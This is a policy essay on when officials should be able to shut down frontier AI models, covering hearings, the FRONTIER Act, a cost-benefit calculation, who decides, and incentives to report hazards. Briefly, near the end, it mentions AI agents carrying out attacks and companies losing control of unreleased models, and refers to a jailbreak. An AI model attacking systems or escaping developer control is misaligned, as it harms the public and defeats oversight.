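If officials must prove that an attack is close before they can stop a model, they may act too late. But if suspicion is enough, they may switch off a useful model for no good reason, or to punish a company they dislike. Even a small chance that a model will contribute to an enormous disaster can justify stopping it first and holding a hearing within days, but tests of what a model can do are a poor guide to that chance. A shutdown power might also make developers less willing to report what they find. The record in cars, medical devices and aviation suggests that some would keep quiet, and that the law can partly prevent this.

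### A hearing before the order, a hearing after it, or a judge

Holding the hearing before the order, as the CPSC usually does, lets a company correct officials' mistakes before anyone loses access to its product. But the product stays on sale in the meantime, so the company has little reason to hurry. When the hearing comes after the order, as at the FDA, the company wants a decision as soon as possible. Officials who doubt their own evidence may want to delay it, so the law has to give them a deadline.

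The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue a provisional order before holding a hearing. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to give the developer all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supported it. The bill (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) doesn't define adequate evidence, and it lets the Secretary choose the hearing officer. It also bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. A company could therefore lose its main product for 45 days on one official's decision, and if the Secretary then let the order lapse, it seems that no court would ever consider whether the facts had justified it.

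Under the general federal rules, a judge can also issue a temporary restraining order without hearing from the developer if waiting would cause irreparable harm. Such an order normally lasts no more than 14 days. The judge would have only the government's account and no technical staff to check it, but officials would have to put that account in writing.

A contested decision takes longer. Anthropic sued the Pentagon on 9 March 2026 for labeling it a "supply chain risk", according to a timeline in the Miami Herald (2026). Judge Rita Lin granted the company a preliminary injunction on 26 March, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported. The ruling came 17 days after the suit, one day less than the June shutdown lasted.

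Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that, under California's recommendations, the state would intervene only if the developer couldn't or wouldn't contain the danger itself. A shutdown order would then stay in force while the developer challenged it in court, so the challenge wouldn't delay the shutdown.

The amount of proof required should depend on how long the order will last. Officials who learned of a danger a day ago can't be expected to prove much, and they shouldn't have to if their order expires in ten days. Keeping an order in place for months should require better evidence, because by then officials have had time to test the model.

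### An illustrative calculation

A simple rule can help officials decide whether to wait for a hearing. They should act first if p × H is greater than C, where:

- p is the probability that the model will contribute to a disaster during the delay
- H is the size of that disaster
- C is the cost of shutting the model down for that time if the shutdown turns out to be unnecessary.

The numbers below are illustrative and aren't estimates for any real model. Suppose the weapons-capable model could contribute to an attack that killed 100,000 people. At $10 million a life, a round figure a little below what American agencies use when they weigh safety rules, the loss would be $1 trillion. Withdrawing the model would cost its ten million users an average of $2 each a day, or $200 million over ten days. Moving them back to an earlier, safer model would cost 20 cents each a day, or $20 million over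 the same period.

| Chance of an attack in a year | Expected harm during a ten-day delay | Withdraw the model before the hearing? (cost: $200 million) | Return users to the earlier model before the hearing? (cost: $20 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About $270 million | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | About $27 million | No | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | About $2.7 million | No | No |

If the chance is one in 10,000 a year, officials can reasonably wait ten days for a hearing before either sending users back to the earlier model or withdrawing the service altogether. If it is one in 100, waiting isn't reasonable for either remedy. At one in 1,000, officials should send users back to the earlier model at once but hold the hearing before withdrawing the service. Officials can therefore act on much weaker evidence when they have a less disruptive, partial remedy available.

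The size of the disaster matters just as much. Suppose the model could help only with a cyberattack that would do $1 billion of damage, roughly the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Withdrawing it before a hearing would be worthwhile only if the attack had at least a 20 percent chance of happening within the ten days. If Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 jailbreak was right, it was probably better to wait for a hearing in that case.

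A longer delay makes a wrong decision more harmful, but it doesn't change these answers by itself, because the expected harm and the losses from a shutdown both grow each day. Users and the public can probably tolerate a mistake that a hearing corrects in ten days, but they shouldn't have to tolerate one that lasts five years, as the CPSC's dispute with Amazon did.

Much of the disruption from a shutdown comes at the start, before people have found a substitute. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that businesses' workflows "could be disrupted overnight". Smaller companies may suffer most, since they are less likely to have a second model ready. Officials would have more reason to wait for a hearing before ordering a shutdown if it could take place tomorrow than if it were ten days away.

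The rule should count only harm that an order would prevent, which may be very little if rival models are just as capable.

### Why a capability test doesn't supply the probability

The evaluator's test shows only what help the model can give. For an attack to happen, someone must also want to make a biological weapon, choose this model, get past its filters, obtain the materials, succeed in the laboratory and avoid the police. The test provides little evidence about most of these steps. If officials estimated the chance of each of the six and were wrong by a factor of two in the same direction every time, their overall estimate would be wrong by a factor of 64, enough to move a model most of the way from the bottom row of the table to the top.

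Past attacks aren't much help in estimating the risk either. No terrorist has killed anywhere near 100,000 people with a biological weapon, and the smaller attacks that have happened didn't involve AI.

Khan points out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating models' cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. The FRONTIER Act partly allows for this. It requires the Secretary to prepare a technical assessment before making a final finding only if the Secretary has already published relevant methods, so a Secretary who never published any could skip the assessment.

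According to the International AI Safety Report, early action on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared or make it impossible to reduce the risk (quoted in California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

Officials can improve their estimate by looking at how people use the model. A hosted model's records may show whether anyone has seriously tried to get help with a weapon, and how far they got. If investigators found several such attempts in the weeks before a hearing, the case for holding the hearing first would be weaker. The case for letting officials act first would weaken if their orders were repeatedly found unjustified at hearings, for example if officials had to lift eight of the first ten.

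### Who should decide

The Center for American Progress worries about any president having sole control over which models the public can use. It argues that under the administration's unpublished framework, officials could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. A president could also hold back one company's model while approving a rival's, perhaps one in which his family had invested. These examples are hypothetical, but Just Security found it unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic in June. The Center would still let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily if it had to disclose what it was doing, if the developer could go to court, and perhaps if Congress could overrule it.

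Supporters of a single decision-maker can reply that committees handle emergencies poorly. Congress accepted this argument for nuclear power. The five members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission struggled to make decisions together during the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and a reorganisation the next year gave the chairman sole authority in emergencies. Chairman Gregory Jaczko relied on this authority after the Fukushima disaster in 2011. Critics objected that the damaged reactors were in Japan and that he hadn't clearly told the other commissioners he was using it.

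Both House bills would give the power to a cabinet secretary. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce wouldn't need the new Under Secretary for AI Security to agree, so a politician could shut down a model that the government's expert thought was safe. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days, which is a useful check. The Secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so the public might first hear of a provisional order from the developer.

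An independent commission could spread the decision among people from both parties. Members who disagreed with a decision could publish their reasons, which would make a politically motivated order harder to hide. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers, according to the California State Assembly. But a commission can't act if too many of its seats are empty. The CPSC couldn't order a recall for about seven months in 2007 because it had lost its quorum. The president can now remove the CPSC's members at will, so a new AI commission might not be very independent.

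The evidence suggests that political leaders influence safety regulators whatever their legal form. A 1991 study by the political scientists B. Dan Wood and Richard Waterman examined seven federal agencies, including the FDA, NHTSA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, under Presidents Carter and Reagan. All seven changed their activity in response to political pressure, and new appointments had more effect than budgets or legislation. Some of the seven were independent commissions, so their structure evidently didn't protect them completely.

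More recent evidence is less systematic. Safety Research & Strategies' *With Rosekind Gone, NHTSA Retreats* reports that the agency's penalties collapsed after Mark Rosekind, an Obama appointee who had fined carmakers heavily, left in 2017. The only fine in 2018 was $20,000, against one car dealer. The consultancy thinks enforcement depends on which party is in power, but also mentions the theory that Rosekind had frightened the industry into obeying the rules. We can't tell from the number of fines which explanation is right.

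In 2011 the FDA was ready to let girls of any age buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription, but Kathleen Sebelius, the Health Secretary, overruled it. Sixteen months later, a federal judge called her decision politically motivated and scientifically unjustified. A developer whose model is offline can't wait that long, so court review of a shutdown needs a short deadline.

A court is the most independent of the three bodies. Judge Lin's injunction shows that a judge will sometimes protect a company in a dispute with the administration. But judges decide only the cases that someone brings to them, so a court could stop officials from punishing a developer they disliked but couldn't act if they ignored a dangerous model from a developer they favoured. Courts also can't easily monitor a developer's repairs for months, so an agency would have to do most of the work even if a judge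 made the decision.

If independent testers found two models equally dangerous and an official stopped only the one whose developer had criticised the president, that should worry people who trust a single official to decide. People who prefer a commission or a court should reconsider if a confirmed danger stayed in place for weeks because the commission deadlocked or the court had other cases.

### Whether developers would stop reporting

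Maldonado's fear that recalls will make companies less open is understandable after the events of June. Any developer or outside evaluator considering reporting a jailbreak now knows that Amazon's warning led to a shutdown the next day.

Research on car recalls gives this fear some support. Rupp and Taylor's *Who Initiates Recalls and Who Cares?* (2002) examined recalls by the six largest carmakers between 1980 and 1998. Carmakers were more likely to start inexpensive recalls themselves, while the government tended to start larger recalls, of older models and from financially weak companies. By this logic, a developer would be less likely to volunteer to withdraw its best model, because doing so would be very expensive. But the government's recalls also involved less hazardous defects, which suggests that carmakers didn't usually leave the worst dangers for NHTSA to find.

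Companies also hide hazards that would be cheap to fix. The ignition switch that General Motors took so long to recall needed only an inexpensive part. NHTSA considered opening an investigation in 2007 and 2010 but decided against it both times. GM may have stayed quiet partly because nobody seemed likely to make it act.

GM later paid $900 million to settle a criminal case. In 2014, the year the scandal broke, carmakers recalled about 64 million vehicles in the United States, nearly three times as many as the year before. Fear of punishment probably contributed, but so did GM's review of its other cars and a separate crisis over exploding airbags.

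A legal duty to report produces many reports, but some arrive late. Medical device manufacturers normally have 30 days to report adverse events to the FDA. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined reports they filed from September 2019 to December 2022. The study covered more than 4.4 million reports, of which 13.6 percent were late, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late*. Manufacturers filed over two-thirds of the late reports more than six months after learning of the problem. Many other reports had missing or invalid dates.

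Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events* (2025) notes that three manufacturers were responsible for about half the late reports. If fear of a recall were the main reason for delay, late reports would probably be spread across more companies. Poor administration at a few companies might explain much of the delay, though the study measured only how late the reports were, not why. It also couldn't count reports that manufacturers never sent. In an editorial on the study, quoted in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025), other researchers argue that regulators should also use data from routine medical care to look for problems themselves. A regulator with access to a hosted model could similarly run its own tests instead of waiting for the developer to report.

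Companies sometimes ask for confidentiality in return for reporting, but publicity can also be useful. *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls* (Astvansh, Wang and Wei, 2022) found that managers recalled more products voluntarily when there was more news about the safety of their products, especially negative news. The effect appeared only for serious hazards, and not for involuntary recalls. Complete secrecy would remove the pressure from news coverage, but a public notice after the developer has restricted the model would keep some of it.

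The best evidence for Maldonado's view comes from aviation. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration began offering pilots limited immunity if they reported hazards, but many didn't trust an agency that could also take away their licences. The next year it asked NASA, which had no power over pilots, to collect the reports and remove the names. NASA has since received about two million reports. In 2001 Denmark made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and mostly protected those who filed them from punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900, but the same law made reporting compulsory, so immunity can't explain the whole increase.

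These programmes protect the person who reports, but aviation officials can still ground an unsafe aircraft. An AI law could likewise protect evaluators and engineers who report a danger. It could also spare developers any fine for dangers they report promptly, and punish concealment severely. But a developer that reported could still face a shutdown, which might cost it far more than a fine, so under a voluntary system it would still have a reason to keep quiet.

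Employees may come forward when their company doesn't. Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai, wanted regulators to act, so he told NHTSA that the company was neglecting defects in its engines. Hyundai and its affiliate Kia later agreed to penalties, and in 2021 NHTSA paid him more than $24 million, its first award to a whistleblower.

An outside evaluator usually needs the developer's permission to test a model thoroughly, and may lose that access, or future work, if it reports something that leads to a shutdown. The FRONTIER Act would create a confidential channel for the public to report critical safety incidents, but only large developers could use its channel for reporting catastrophic risk. An evaluator that found a dangerous capability before anyone had misused it might have nowhere to report it, unless the evaluator was the developer's licensed verifier.

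None of these studies tests whether the threat of a shutdown discourages voluntary reports, and hidden hazards are hard to study. Damavandi and Astvansh (2024) note that earlier research on regulators' investigations had looked only at those that led to a recall. Astvansh, Ball and Josefy (2022) compiled some of the data needed for a better test, covering 2,120 recalls by 27 carmakers from 2009 to 2018 and how long each company took to decide on a recall after learning of the defect. Researchers could check whether those decisions became faster after GM's punishment, although companies supply the dates themselves.

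The evidence from AI covers only a few months so far. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed attacks by their own agents after the June order, so the order evidently didn't stop all disclosure. But Hugging Face had already made one of those attacks public, and a developer expects such incidents to come out eventually. A dangerous capability that only the developer's own engineers know about is much easier to hide. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and nineteen other organisations complained that AI companies hadn't been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. No American official had a clear statutory power to order a shutdown at the time, so the companies' silence must have had other causes too.

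Developers would also find it easier to report a problem if they knew what would follow. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* calls for published criteria that define which capabilities trigger a review and how severe a problem must be before the government restricts a model. If most reports led to a repair and only a few to a shutdown, developers would have less to fear from reporting.

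The most useful measure would be the share of dangerous capabilities that developers report before anyone else finds them. Regulators could estimate it by testing a random sample of models and comparing the results with the developers' reports. If the share fell sharply after the first statutory shutdown, and developers also ran fewer dangerous-capability tests, supporters of the shutdown power would have to take Maldonado's warning more seriously. If the share held steady, or rose once developers that reported late had paid large penalties, her supporters should accept that companies can report honestly even when a report might lead regulators to shut down their model.
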